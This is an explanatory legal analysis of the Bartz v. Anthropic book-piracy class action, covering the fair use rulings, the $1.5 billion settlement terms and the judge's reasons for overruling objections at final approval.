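# Why the court overruled the objections to Anthropic's $1.5 billion book piracy settlement

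## What was the court asked to approve?

*Bartz v. Anthropic* is a class action that three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, filed in August 2024 in the federal district court in San Francisco. They accused Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, of infringing their copyrights by copying their books from pirate websites and training its models on them. A year later, about three months before the trial was due to start, the two sides agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, the largest copyright class settlement in history. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement on 20 July 2026 and overruled every objection.

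In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of a large group, and the result binds everyone in the group who does not opt out. The group here is the authors, publishers and other owners of rights in 482,460 books. Almost none of them took part in the negotiations, so the two sides could not end the case without a judge's approval.

### The lawsuit

Judge William Alsup, who had the case until the end of 2025, laid out the facts in the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025). In early 2021 Ben Mann, a cofounder of Anthropic, downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis (LibGen), and in July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). In 2024 Anthropic instead bought millions of print books, often second-hand, and had contractors cut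 off the bindings and scan the pages. The company put all these copies in one central library, which it planned to keep "forever", and its engineers picked books from it to train language models.

Anthropic's defence was fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the work. On 23 June 2025 Alsup applied these factors separately to each of Anthropic's uses of the books. He ruled that training was fair use, calling it "exceedingly transformative". Scanning was also fair use, because each digital copy only replaced a paper one that Anthropic had bought. Every factor weighed against the pirated library. Anthropic had argued that the downloads were a step towards training and should be excused too. Alsup rejected this because the company had kept pirated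 books even after deciding never to train on them, and because it could have bought the authors' books, as it later did.

The authors had not yet won on the pirated library. Only Anthropic had asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, so Alsup had to read every disputed fact in the authors' favour. He refused Anthropic's request and sent the claim over the pirated copies to a jury. He wrote more cautiously in the Northern District of California's *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025) that the downloading was not fair use, "at least not on the summary judgment record". When the authors negotiated the settlement, they had lost on training and had a strong but unproven case on the downloads.

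On 17 July 2025, three weeks after the fair use ruling, Alsup decided who could sue together. In the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025), he allowed a class action for books from LibGen and PiLiMi that had a standard book number and a timely US copyright registration. He refused a class for the scanned books and another for Books3, whose files came with too little information to identify titles and authors reliably. Bartz and Johnson had transferred their rights to their own companies, so he named those companies, Andrea Bartz, Inc. and MJ + KJ Inc., as class representatives alongside Graeber. He appointed Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser as class counsel, the lawyers for the whole class.

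Certification greatly increased the damages Anthropic could face. US copyright law lets owners collect statutory damages, a sum for each work, without proving any actual loss, and that sum can reach $150,000 for wilful infringement. Anthropic's lawyers had multiplied $150,000 by five million books, for a total of $750 billion, to argue that a class action would be ruinous. Alsup replied that the precedents of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court above him, did not let him refuse to certify a class on the ground that the defendant might owe too much. He also thought that without a class action "there will likely be no action at all", because few authors could sue such a company alone.

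Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit to review the certification and tried to pause the case in the meantime. Alsup refused to pause it on 11 August and kept the trial date of 1 December. Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026) describes what followed; it is the plaintiffs' account, but this part is mostly dates. A first mediator had held several unsuccessful sessions after the court allowed talks in May. In August a second mediator, the former federal judge Layn Phillips, helped the parties agree on a binding term sheet. They signed it on 25 August 2025, four days before the deadline for gathering evidence, and signed the full agreement on 5 September.

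### The terms

Anthropic pays $1.5 billion plus interest into a fund, and none of it goes back to the company if claims fall short. The money comes in four payments:

- $300 million within five business days of preliminary approval, which Anthropic paid in October 2025
- $300 million within five business days of final approval
- $450 million by 25 September 2026
- $450 million by 25 September 2027 (a Saturday; the notice to class members has the following Monday)

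The two larger payments carry interest, and they come due early if Anthropic raises enough new capital. Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser reported that the first such financing had taken place by March 2026, so $750 million would be paid soon after final approval.

The settlement covers only books on the Works List, a searchable list of 482,460 titles. The plaintiffs' lawyers and experts compiled it by matching Anthropic's files against copyright and book-number records. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for up to 500,000 works, and another $3,000 for each work beyond that. Before lawyers' fees and administrative costs, this would be $3,000 per book for a list of 500,000, and is about $3,100 per book for the shorter final list.

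The settlement pays the same amount for every book with a valid claim, regardless of how many people hold rights to it, and that amount rises if some books go unclaimed. An author and a publisher who both hold rights to a book share its payment. For trade and university press books, the claim form offers an even split, which either side can refuse if their contract provides for something else. Textbook contracts vary too much for a standard split, so the rights holders state what share they believe they should have. A special master, a court-appointed referee, settles disputes the rights holders cannot resolve themselves.

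Besides paying, Anthropic must destroy the files it downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi and any copies made from them. It must do so within 30 days of final judgment, or later if another legal duty requires it to preserve the files. The terms don't require it to delete any models. Anthropic also declared that no part of either collection was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. The declaration covers only commercially released models, and the Northern District of California had found in its fair use order that Anthropic used portions of both collections to train various models.

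In return, class members release Anthropic from certain claims. Class counsel's brief describes these as claims about "past torrenting" (torrenting is the file-sharing method Anthropic used). The full text of the release, which the court had printed in the Northern District of California's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement*, is much broader. It also covers past scanning, storage and use of the listed books, including the training of AI models. Class members keep all claims about Anthropic's conduct after 25 August 2025, the output of its models, and books that are not on the list. Anthropic gets no licence to use the books in future.

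### What class members could do

Owners of rights in a listed book belonged to the class automatically, even if they never received the letter announcing the settlement. The Northern District of California set out four choices for them in its notice.

| Choice | Payment from the fund | Right to sue over the same claims |
|---|---|---|
| File a claim | Yes, if the claim is valid | No |
| Opt out (leave the class) | No | Yes |
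| Object (ask the court to refuse the deal) | Yes, with a valid claim as well | No, if the court approves |
| Do nothing | Only if a co-owner's claim establishes a share | No, unless a co-owner opts out |

If one owner of a book opted it out of the settlement, every other owner of that book was opted out too, so an author who wanted to sue could cost the publisher its share, and a publisher could do the same to an author. The settlement administrator, a company that handles notices and claims, had to tell the other owners when this happened. An owner who had opted out could rejoin until early March 2026, but the court forbade owners to ask for or accept money for rejoining.

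Class members cannot both object and opt out. Someone who opts out has no further stake in the settlement and cannot object to it, while an objector stays in the class and is bound by the settlement if the objection fails. A sole owner who does nothing is worst off, because they give up their claims and receive no money.

### Why a judge had to agree

In an ordinary lawsuit, the parties can settle without a court's approval. A class settlement needs approval because it disposes of the rights of people who never signed it and may never have heard of it. Once the lawyers on both sides have reached a deal, they also stop opposing each other. The defendant wants the widest release for the least money, and class counsel, whose fees come out of the fund, may prefer a safe payment now to a better result for the class later. Courts do not assume that these incentives shaped a given settlement, but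 a judge has to check. Under Rule 23(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the judge may approve a class settlement only if it is "fair, reasonable, and adequate", a test with several parts that the next section covers.

A judge reviews a class settlement in two stages. At preliminary approval, the judge decides whether the settlement is likely to win final approval and, if so, orders notice to the class. The judge makes the final decision after class members have had a chance to respond.

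After a hearing on 8 September 2025, Alsup postponed his decision on preliminary approval and put 34 questions to the parties, who answered in 53 pages. At his suggestion, they agreed that every listed book met the conditions for class membership, so owners had to prove only that they held the rights. He had the complete release put into the notice and made counsel remove wording that guaranteed payment. He gave preliminary approval from the bench on 25 September and explained it in a written opinion on 17 October.

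A judge who can withhold approval therefore has some influence over the terms, at least early on. Objectors arrived later and were in a weaker position. "You cannot ask the Court to order a different Settlement," the court told them in the notice. The court could only approve or reject this one, and rejection meant no payments and a return to litigation. That suited an objector who wanted a trial, but it would not give the many others what they wanted, which was the same deal with more money or more books.

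### From preliminary approval to the final order

In December 2025, Judge Alsup, who had shaped the case, noted in the Northern District of California's *Judge's Memorandum Regarding Petitions for Fees and Costs, and Order* (2025) that he would take inactive status within days. The court then randomly reassigned the case to Judge Martínez-Olguín. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *As Judge Alsup retires, Bartz v. Anthropic reassigned to Judge Martínez-Olguín* (2025) reproduces the order and adds that she had earlier presided over a suit by book authors against OpenAI. Alsup had already examined the settlement closely, and Martínez-Olguín's final order repeatedly quotes his opinion on the risks of a trial, the lack of collusion and the value of the payment.

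The original notice is out of date on several deadlines. The deadline for opting out and objecting was first 7 January 2026. The parties agreed to extend it to 29 January, as Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2026) reported. But nobody had told the class about that extension, and according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Martínez-Olguín will allow extension to opt out in Bartz v. Anthropic* (2026), the new judge asked for another one, this time with notice. The administrator's website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, has the later deadline for claims.

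| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 August 2024 | The authors sue Anthropic |
| 23 June 2025 | Alsup rules on fair use |
| 17 July 2025 | Alsup certifies the class |
| 25 August 2025 | The parties sign a term sheet |
| 5 September 2025 | The parties sign the full agreement |
| 25 September 2025 | Preliminary approval |
| 17 October 2025 | Alsup's written opinion on preliminary approval |
| End of December 2025 | The case passes to Martínez-Olguín |
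| 9 February 2026 | Deadline for opt-outs and objections |
| 30 March 2026 | Deadline for claims (originally 23 March) |
| 14 May 2026 | Final approval hearing (originally 23 April) |
| 20 July 2026 | Final approval |

The judge dated the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) Monday 20 July, and the court's filing stamp shows the same date. Some accounts get the approval date wrong. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), for example, puts it on a Tuesday, which would be 21 July.

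In her 23-page ruling, Martínez-Olguín found the settlement fair, reasonable and adequate, approved the plan for dividing the money and entered final judgment. She had read submissions from 54 class members and people who believed they belonged to the class, a few of whom wrote in support. She overruled all the objections and also struck those from people outside the class because they had no standing to object. Class counsel had asked for $187.5 million in fees, and she awarded them about $101.6 million.

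## How did the court decide that the settlement was fair?

A court reviewing a class settlement must decide whether it is fair, free of collusion and consistent with the plaintiffs' duties to the class, but need not decide whether it is "ideal or the best outcome". Martínez-Olguín had written this in an unrelated case six months earlier, and Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser quoted it to her. This standard put many objectors at a disadvantage because they argued that the deal should have been better.

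The judge also could not rewrite the agreement, because it is a contract and the two sides have not agreed to any other terms. Objectors had been warned of this in the notice. Some objectors asked for a licensing scheme or the deletion of AI models. She wrote in the Northern District of California's final order that such requests "go beyond the scope of this Settlement".

The judge had more freedom over matters that the agreement left to the court. The agreement capped the lawyers' fees without fixing an amount, so she could award about $86 million less than class counsel wanted and leave that money in the fund for the class. She could also decide whether to accept late opt-outs.

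### The four findings under Rule 23(e)(2)

Since 2018 the text of Rule 23(e)(2) has listed four points for the judge to consider:

- whether the class representatives and class counsel have adequately represented the class
- whether the two sides negotiated at arm's length, meaning as real opponents
- whether the relief for the class is adequate
- whether the settlement treats class members equitably relative to each other

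Martínez-Olguín found for the settlement on all four.

Alsup had left open whether the class representatives adequately represented publishers. None of them is a publisher, although publishers hold rights in many of the books. He wrote in the Northern District of California's preliminary opinion that the absence of publishers "might be a problem", and that if so it would surface once people filed claims and objections. The problem largely didn't surface. Publishers' associations backed the settlement, and the publishers that objected did so on other grounds, such as the list of eligible books. Two authors complained instead that the plan for dividing the money favoured publishers.

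Judge Martínez-Olguín wrote that no objection challenged the adequacy of the class representatives. But according to class counsel's brief, Lea Victoria Bishop had challenged it, arguing that the representatives' publishing contracts were "highly atypical". Counsel answered that they had studied many other contracts too. The judge had already ruled that Bishop was not a class member, which may be why she did not count the objection, but she never addressed Bishop's argument.

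Four other people accused class counsel of representing the class badly. The judge overruled their objections and said she would give more detail later in the order. There she answered their complaints about the payout, the list of books and the lack of a trial. She discussed the lawyers' work again only when she set their fees, finding that the class had received "quality representation".

The judge had good grounds for her finding about the negotiations. Talks with a first mediator had failed, Anthropic was asking the Ninth Circuit to overturn the class certification, and the trial was about three months away when the two sides settled.

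Judge Martínez-Olguín had to weigh the money against the cost, risk and delay of a trial and appeals. She also had to consider how the money would reach class members, how and when the lawyers would be paid, and whether the parties had made any side agreements. She found that $1.5 billion was meaningful relief given what the class might realistically have won. She also approved the distribution method, under which co-owners named on someone else's claim receive a cheque without filing their own. Class counsel reported that no side agreement modified the settlement.

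The timing of the lawyers' pay remains unresolved. Under the agreement, class counsel receive their fee in instalments that match Anthropic's payments into the fund. But Alsup had recorded a promise that they would collect it as class members were paid from the fund. Martínez-Olguín cited both without reconciling them, though she held back 10% of the fee until counsel account for the distribution.

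**Equal treatment.** The settlement pays the same amount for every book. Alsup thought this fair because Anthropic had pirated all the books in the same way. One objector, Dale Carson, wanted more for books that serve an important function than for "fiction and humor", and more for books that Anthropic's models referred to often. Class counsel replied that Anthropic had downloaded millions of files without regard to any one title's value, and that anyone who wanted more could have opted out and sued. Martínez-Olguín overruled Carson's objection without discussing it.

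### The Ninth Circuit's seven factors

Courts in the Ninth Circuit were using their own list of factors long before 2018, drawn from two of the circuit's decisions, *Hanlon v. Chrysler* (1998) and *Churchill Village v. General Electric* (2004). The appeals court said in 2025 that the key factors are now "baked into the text of Rule 23(e)", and that judges can still consider the others. Martínez-Olguín found seven of the eight factors in *Churchill Village* satisfied and left out the other, the presence of a government participant, because there was none.

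| Factor | What she relied on |
|---|---|
| Strength of the plaintiffs' case | A strong claim over the downloads, but no certainty of winning |
| Risk, expense, complexity and likely length of further litigation | A loss would have left the class with nothing, and either side could have appealed |
| Risk of losing class status before the end of a trial | Anthropic's request for a Ninth Circuit review of the certification was fully briefed |
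| Amount offered | $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book |
| Evidence gathered and stage of the case | Extensive discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial) |
| Experience and views of counsel | Experienced lawyers who considered the result fair |
| Reaction of class members | Claims for 91.3% of the books, with few opt-outs and objections |

Of these factors, the views of counsel carry the least weight, because a judge reviews class settlements partly to check on the lawyers who made them.

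Alsup had been less worried about the class losing its certification than the final order suggests. He saw "almost no risk" that the main issues would undo the certification before a verdict, and only some risk from disputes over who owned which rights. Martínez-Olguín did not quote this assessment. Anthropic's petition posed a separate risk because it asked a higher court to review the certification.

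The evidence on discovery is solid, but the page count makes it look stronger than it is. Class counsel reported that Anthropic had produced more than two million pages, but about 1.6 million of them arrived in the last five and a half weeks before the term sheet, so the lawyers had little time to absorb them. The 20 depositions, which included many of Anthropic's cofounders and the people who downloaded the collections, are better evidence that the lawyers knew their case. Class counsel also said that discovery had changed the case, because Anthropic did not disclose its use of LibGen and PiLiMi until just before the briefing on class certification and fair use.

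### Signs of collusion

Class counsel could accept a poor deal for the class in exchange for a generous fee. Direct proof of such a trade is rare, so judges look for warning signs that the Ninth Circuit described in *In re Bluetooth Headset Products Liability Litigation* (2011). One is a fee that takes an outsized share of the settlement. Another is a "clear sailing" clause, in which the defendant promises not to contest the lawyers' fee request. A third is reversion, in which unclaimed money goes back to the defendant.

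Martínez-Olguín found none of these. Anthropic gets no money back, the agreement lets it challenge the fees, and class counsel had agreed to ask for no more than 25% of the fund and received nothing from Anthropic in return.

The absence of reversion is the most convincing of the three. A defendant that gets unclaimed money back benefits from weak notice and difficult claim forms, and Anthropic had no such incentive. The absence of a clear sailing clause, a promise not to contest the lawyers' fees, proves little for the same reason. Any cut in the fees would go to the class, so Anthropic had nothing to gain from contesting them.

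Martínez-Olguín's power to set the fee protected the class from an excessive one. The 25% cap was weak protection because it would have allowed a fee of $375 million, and she later decided that even half of that would be a windfall.

### What the class's response shows

By 16 April 2026, rights holders had claimed 440,490 of the 482,460 listed books, or 91.3%. The settlement administrator had received 350 valid and timely opt-outs covering 1,802 books, about 0.4% of the list. By the hearing on 14 May, the claims rate had reached 92.77%, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Final Approval of Class Settlement Hearing in Bartz v. Anthropic recap* (2026).

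Martínez-Olguín called the response "overwhelmingly favorable". She cited the claims rate in overruling an objection by Pierce Story, who had written in December 2025 that participation did "not bode well". The rate had risen enough by the time she ruled that his objection no longer held, though it was reasonable when he made it. Class counsel's later figures imply that owners had then claimed fewer than a fifth of the books.

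The rate is high for a class action. *McLaughlin on Class Actions*, a treatise that class counsel cited in their revised draft of the final order, puts typical participation at 10% to 15% in settlements where members have to file claims. But such comparisons are rough, because many of the other rates are percentages of people and this one is a percentage of books. Class counsel, for example, compared their early figure of 54% of books with a case in which 9.26% of 9,374 class members had filed claims. The payments also differ, and far more people will fill in a form for a share of $3,000 than for $10.

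The number of books claimed also doesn't show who decided to file. A book counts as claimed if either its author or its publisher files a claim, and one publisher can claim thousands of books. On 19 March, class counsel reported 99,450 claims for 264,809 books and said that some of the largest class members had yet to file. Four weeks later, the total had risen by 175,681 books. Bulk filing by large publishers would explain much of that increase, but the court's figures don't separate publishers from authors, so nobody can tell from them what share of authors filed a claim.

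Filing a claim also did not necessarily mean supporting the settlement. Class counsel wrote that class members had "voted overwhelmingly to accept it", but the deadline for opting out was 9 February and the deadline for claims was 30 March. Between those dates, class members could only choose whether to ask for money. About two fifths of the claimed books were claimed after 19 March. Objectors could file claims too, so even an owner who wanted the court to reject the deal could raise the claim rate. The rate is good evidence that the money will reach the owners of most books, which is one of the things the judge had to check, but it is much weaker evidence that those owners thought the price was fair.

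The low number of opt-outs is better evidence that class members accepted the deal, because they had a real chance to leave before the deadline. They were also better informed than most class members, since the case had been in the news for months and outside firms were urging authors to leave the class and sue. Yet opting out made sense mainly for owners who were prepared to bring their own lawsuit, and Alsup had doubted that many authors could afford one, so some who stayed may have disliked the deal but had no better option.

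The 54 objections and comments are few for a class of this size. *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court* (Pawlak, 2026) gives a slightly different count of 53 objections. Three of the submissions expressed support and others came from people outside the class, so neither number counts only unhappy class members. Class counsel attributed nine of the first 41 to non-members. In *Churchill Village*, the Ninth Circuit upheld a settlement that had drawn 45 objections and 500 opt-outs from a class of 90,000.

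Writers' and publishers' organisations provided more direct evidence of approval. The Authors Guild, the Association of American Publishers and several other groups, which had the expertise to judge the terms, filed declarations supporting the settlement. But they were not entirely detached, because representatives of authors and publishers had helped to design the plan for dividing the money, and class counsel also represent the plaintiffs in *Authors Guild v. OpenAI*.

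### Alsup's opinion and the lawyers' draft

Martínez-Olguín took much of her reasoning on fairness from Alsup's preliminary opinion, in which he had applied the lower standard for preliminary approval. For instance, she supported her finding that there was no sign of collusion by citing his statement that the settlement "will likely be found to lack collusion". She also relied on his opinion in assessing the strength of the case, the extent of discovery and the quality of the lawyers.

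This was reasonable for facts that could not have changed since October 2025, because Alsup knew the case far better than the judge who inherited it. But he had called it "premature" to assess the class's response, so the claims, opt-outs and objections were her main new evidence on fairness.

Her other starting point was a draft by class counsel, the lawyers defending the settlement. They filed their *[Proposed] Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) on 20 March. On 8 April, Martínez-Olguín told them to revise it to address additional objections, mark their changes and email her a Word version (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order*, 2026). They filed a revised *[Proposed] Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) on 30 April, and later a second supplemental draft.

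Proposed orders are routine in US courts, and the judge takes responsibility for whatever she signs. She kept most of the draft's structure, many of its replies to objectors and, almost word for word, its closing list of findings. She also kept class counsel's mistaken description of $3,000 as four times the minimum damages for "willful" infringement. The minimum for ordinary infringement is $750, and wilfulness raises only the maximum, as Alsup correctly states in a quotation beside the error.

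She also made substantial changes to the April version:

| Subject | Class counsel's draft | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' fees | $187.5 million | About $101.6 million |
| Award to each class representative | $50,000 | $15,000 |
| Late opt-outs by Laura Esquivel and Jordi Castells | Refused | Allowed |
| Objections sent late or to the wrong place | Rejected partly on that ground | Not rejected on that ground if docketed by 14 May |
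| Reach of the notice | 99.5% of potential class members | 506,194 potential class members, linked to 99.5% of the books |
| Anthropic's statement about training | No commercial model trained on class members' works | No part of LibGen or PiLiMi in the training data of any commercially released model |
| Requests for extra remedies | Refused partly because of the fair use ruling | Refused without mentioning that ruling |

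Two of these changes corrected claims that the evidence did not fully support. Class counsel had treated a percentage of books as a percentage of people. They had also presented Anthropic's statement about two pirated collections as a statement about the books themselves, which the company could have obtained in other ways, such as by buying and scanning them.

Martínez-Olguín also cut some of the lawyers' advocacy, including their statement that they had "ably protected" the class and their argument that outsiders' wish to join showed how good the settlement was. In several places she cited Alsup's opinion where they had cited their own brief. Class counsel may have suggested some of the smaller edits in the last draft, but the cut to their fees was plainly hers. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) calls the fees the only part of the order to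 receive extended treatment. She found the settlement fair, as class counsel's draft had, and made no change that upheld an objection to its terms.

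## Was about $3,000 a book too little?

A common objection was that $1.5 billion was too little. In the Northern District of California's final order, Martínez-Olguín named 20 objectors who had made this argument and answered them all in one paragraph. They had compared the payment with the maximum a jury could award, $150,000 a book. She replied that they were unrealistic about how much could go wrong before any author collected such a sum. Whether the amount was fair depends on how likely the class was to win and how much it would then have received, and she did not estimate either.

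### What the objectors argued

According to Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser's summary, some objectors argued that Anthropic had gained more from the pirated books than it was paying, and that the sum was too small to deter such highly valued AI companies. Others argued that authors had suffered more than $3,000 of harm per book and could have won far more under the statute.

The objectors' most striking numbers came from comparing the payment with the statutory maximum. An author named Hampton, who objected through a lawyer, has 25 books in the settlement. They would bring in about $75,000 under the deal and up to $3.75 million if a jury found that Anthropic had infringed wilfully, according to EIN Presswire's *Authors File Objections to Anthropic Book Settlement Citing Misleading Notice* (2026), a press release about the objection. Another objector, Robert Sappington, calculated that the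 payment per book was 98.8% below the maximum penalty, which he took to be $250,000. Class counsel pointed out that the maximum is $150,000, but the payment is still 98% below that.

Ars Technica's *Anthropic's $1.5B copyright settlement is getting messy as judge delays approval* (2026) quotes two blunter objections. Ruben Lee called the amount "paltry", and Pierce Story called it a "pittance" and accused the lawyers of settling "far too quickly". Class counsel had counted Story as an objector to the amount, but he is not among the judge's 20. Courthouse News Service's *Authors, publishers near final approval of $1.5 billion Anthropic copyright settlement* (2026) reports that a class member told the judge at the May hearing that a one-time payment was not enough while Anthropic kept profiting.

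An objector named Johnson was more worried about other AI companies. Johnson wrote that the settlement set "a dangerous precedent" because they would learn from it that stealing books and settling afterwards costs less than paying for a licence (quoted in Authors Alliance, *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Update*, 2026).

At a trial, the authors' lawyers could have made these arguments about profit and deterrence to a jury free to choose any figure in the statutory range. The Ninth Circuit's *17.37 Copyright—Damages—Statutory Damages*, a model jury instruction, lists factors jurors may consider when they set an award, including the defendant's profits from the infringement and the need to deter future infringement and penalise the infringer.

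### What the statute allows

The U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights § 504* (2024) sets the range for an ordinary award at $750 to $30,000 a work. If the copyright owner proves that the infringement was wilful, the maximum rises to $150,000. If the infringer proves that it did not know it was infringing and had no reason to think so, the minimum falls to $200. The table multiplies each amount by the 482,460 works on the list and compares the totals with the settlement.

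| Amount per work | What it represents | Total for the Works List |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | Minimum for innocent infringement | $96 million |
| $750 | Ordinary minimum | $362 million |
| $3,109 | The settlement, before fees and costs | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 | Ordinary maximum | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 | Maximum for wilful infringement | $72.4 billion |

The highest total is 750 times the lowest. The copyright scholars Samuelson and Wheatland wrote that the law gives "scant guidance" about where in the range an award should fall, and they collected many examples of awards they considered arbitrary, inconsistent or excessive. This made the size of an award at trial hard to predict, even if the authors were sure to win.

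Under the statute, Alsup was right to call $750 the minimum for "ordinary infringement", and Martínez-Olguín was wrong to tie it to "willful infringement" in particular. Her number is correct, because a jury could award as little as $750 against a wilful infringer too. But her wording suggests that wilful infringers have their own minimum, which makes a payment of four times that amount sound more generous than it is.

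Both judges also noted that $750 is the most common award in copyright cases. Alsup took this from a study that class counsel had cited, and he warned in a footnote to his preliminary opinion that the study covers only cases the plaintiffs won and is not limited to class actions. The most common award is a poor guide to what a jury might have awarded against Anthropic. More than half of the awards were below $6,000 a work, but nearly a fifth were above $30,000, and $150,000 was one of the five most common amounts. A defendant that took millions of books from pirate sites could plausibly have faced one of the higher awards.

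Class counsel also argued, less convincingly, that damages could have been as low as "$1 or $5 or $10", because Alsup had remarked at a hearing that Anthropic could lawfully have bought books at a library sale for $1 each and scanned them. The class contained only books whose registration qualified them for statutory damages, and the legal minimum for those is $200 a book. Alsup's remark matters mainly because jurors may consider lost revenue when they choose a figure, and $1 to $10 might be roughly what an author lost when Anthropic didn't buy a copy. Martínez-Olguín did not repeat the remark.

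### What could have gone wrong

The judge answered that the objectors had not made "a realistic assessment of the overall risks and rewards of a trial". She took the phrase from *In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation*, a 2021 decision by the same district court, also about a settlement of statutory damages claims.

A verdict for Anthropic would have left the class with nothing. Alsup had rejected the company's fair use defence for the pirated library, but only on the evidence then before him, and Anthropic could have argued it again at trial. When he refused to pause the case in August 2025, he acknowledged that the jury might find facts vindicating Anthropic "completely".

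The authors could have lost completely at trial, but that does not look like the most likely result. Alsup thought they had a strong case on the downloads. He had also said it would be "straightforward" for them to prove that Anthropic pirated millions of books, according to Law360's *Anthropic Asks 9th Circ. To Review Authors' Class Cert* (2025). An appeal was more dangerous for them. The appeals court would have considered fair use without deferring to Alsup's view, and the Supreme Court could then have taken the case. Class counsel also reported that before Alsup's ruling, no court had recognised, on a full evidentiary record, a claim against an AI company for acquiring pirated works.

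Even if the authors had won at trial, they might have received a small award. They would have had to prove wilfulness to get more than $30,000 a work, and Anthropic could have asked for the $200 minimum by arguing that it reasonably believed its copying was fair use. Of the amounts in the table, $200 looks the least likely, since Anthropic would have had to prove that it had no reason to suspect infringement when it copied from well-known pirate collections. But an award near $750 a work was a realistic possibility, and it would have given the class about a quarter of what the settlement pays.

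The authors risked losing the class on appeal. Rule 23(f) lets a party ask an appeals court to review a class certification before the case ends, though the court can refuse. Anthropic filed its petition on 31 July 2025, two weeks after Alsup certified the class, and followed it with an emergency request to pause the case in the meantime. The authors responded to that request on 25 August, the day the two sides signed the term sheet. The Ninth Circuit then put the matter on hold without ruling.

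Anthropic argued in the petition that Alsup had rushed and that the claims raised too many individual questions, including who owned each copyright and whether it was valid. Alsup had written that, in his experience, competing claims of ownership were unlikely to cause trouble except in the rarest cases. The company replied that a judge's experience could not replace the rigorous analysis Rule 23 requires. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Seeks Appeal of Authors' Class in AI Training Dispute* (2025) reported that the company also said courts routinely refuse to certify copyright classes. If the Ninth Circuit had agreed with Anthropic, the authors would have kept their claims but would have had to bring them separately, which Alsup thought few could afford.

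Martínez-Olguín wrote only one sentence about the petition, saying that it was fully briefed when the parties settled. The first filing she cited for this was instead Anthropic's 14 July request for permission to appeal the fair use ruling. The mistake does not affect her point, because the petition and the authors' opposition were both before the Ninth Circuit by the time of the settlement. She did not discuss how likely the petition was to succeed.

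The class might not have kept all of a very large verdict. A judge can reduce an award that grossly exceeds the evidence. The constitutional guarantee of due process also limits how severely the law can punish a defendant in relation to what it did. Statutory damages can exceed that limit in a class action, because a sum that Congress considered suitable for one infringement grows very large when multiplied by hundreds of thousands. Martínez-Olguín quoted the warning in *Facebook Biometric* that a verdict of several billion dollars "could create its own major risk for the class".

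The passage she quoted mentions only the "potential" for a due process problem. *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), a case about automated phone calls, would have been a stronger precedent. In that case, the Ninth Circuit held that a total award can violate due process even when the amount for each violation is lawful, and it sent a $925 million award back to the trial judge for review on that ground.

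This risk was a strong reason not to expect the $72.4 billion implied by the objectors' preferred figure, but a much weaker reason not to expect a more modest award. If a court had cut the total to $5 billion, for example, that would still have left more than $10,000 for each book, over three times what the settlement pays. Due process gave the class a reason not to count on the maximum, but it doesn't explain why $3,109 was the right amount.

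### How good did the odds have to be?

A trial was worth more than the settlement only if the average award per book, multiplied by the chance of winning and keeping it, exceeded $3,109. If the average award were the maximum of $150,000, a chance of about 2% would have been enough. An average of $30,000 would have required a chance of about 10%, and $10,000 about 31%. At $750, even a certain win would have been worth less than the settlement.

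These percentages are the class's chance of collecting an award, which is lower than its chance of a favourable verdict. To collect, the class needed its certification to survive, the jury to find Anthropic liable, the award to withstand appeals and Anthropic to be able to pay. A class with a strong case surely had more than a 10% chance of winning, which seems to favour the objectors. But if each of the four conditions had a 70% chance, independently of the others, the chance of meeting all of them would be only 24%. The average award would then have to reach about $13,000 a book, or $6.2 billion in total, for a trial to match the settlement.

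Delay slightly further raises the chance of winning that the class would need for a trial to match the settlement. If appeals took four years and the money lost 5% of its value each year, that chance would rise from about 10% to 13% at $30,000 a book. Many class members would also have had good reason to accept less than the average value of a trial. An author with one book may prefer $3,000 to a one-in-ten chance of $35,000, even though the gamble pays slightly more on average.

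The 70% figures are only an illustration, but they show that the disagreement is about how much a jury would have awarded. An average award of $13,000 would not have required a finding of wilfulness, because it is less than half of the ordinary maximum. Somebody who expected an angry jury could reasonably think the class settled for too little, but the settlement would look excellent to anyone who expected the jury to stay near the minimum, as many juries have done.

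Martínez-Olguín did not say which of these she expected. She wrote that the objectors pointed to the wide range of possible damages but did "not convincingly explain" why the settlement was insufficient given the risks. That is a fair criticism of an objection that cites only the $150,000 maximum. But individual authors would have found it hard to give such an explanation, because most of them had no access to the two million pages that Anthropic had handed over. Class counsel did have access, but their brief for final approval lists the risks of a trial at length without estimating any of the probabilities.

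The law did not require her to make the calculation. Rule 23(e)(2) requires a judge to consider "the costs, risks, and delay of trial and appeal", but it gives no formula. In *Rodriguez v. West Publishing* (2009), the Ninth Circuit declined to require judges to calculate the expected value of a trial before approving a settlement. It had already held in *Officers for Justice* (1982) that a settlement is not inadequate merely because it pays a fraction of the potential recovery. Class counsel cited that decision and *Cottle v. Plaid* (2021), in which a court approved individual payments of $10 to $39 although the statute allowed $5,000 for each violation. The authors' settlement paid a share of the statutory maximum several times larger than that.

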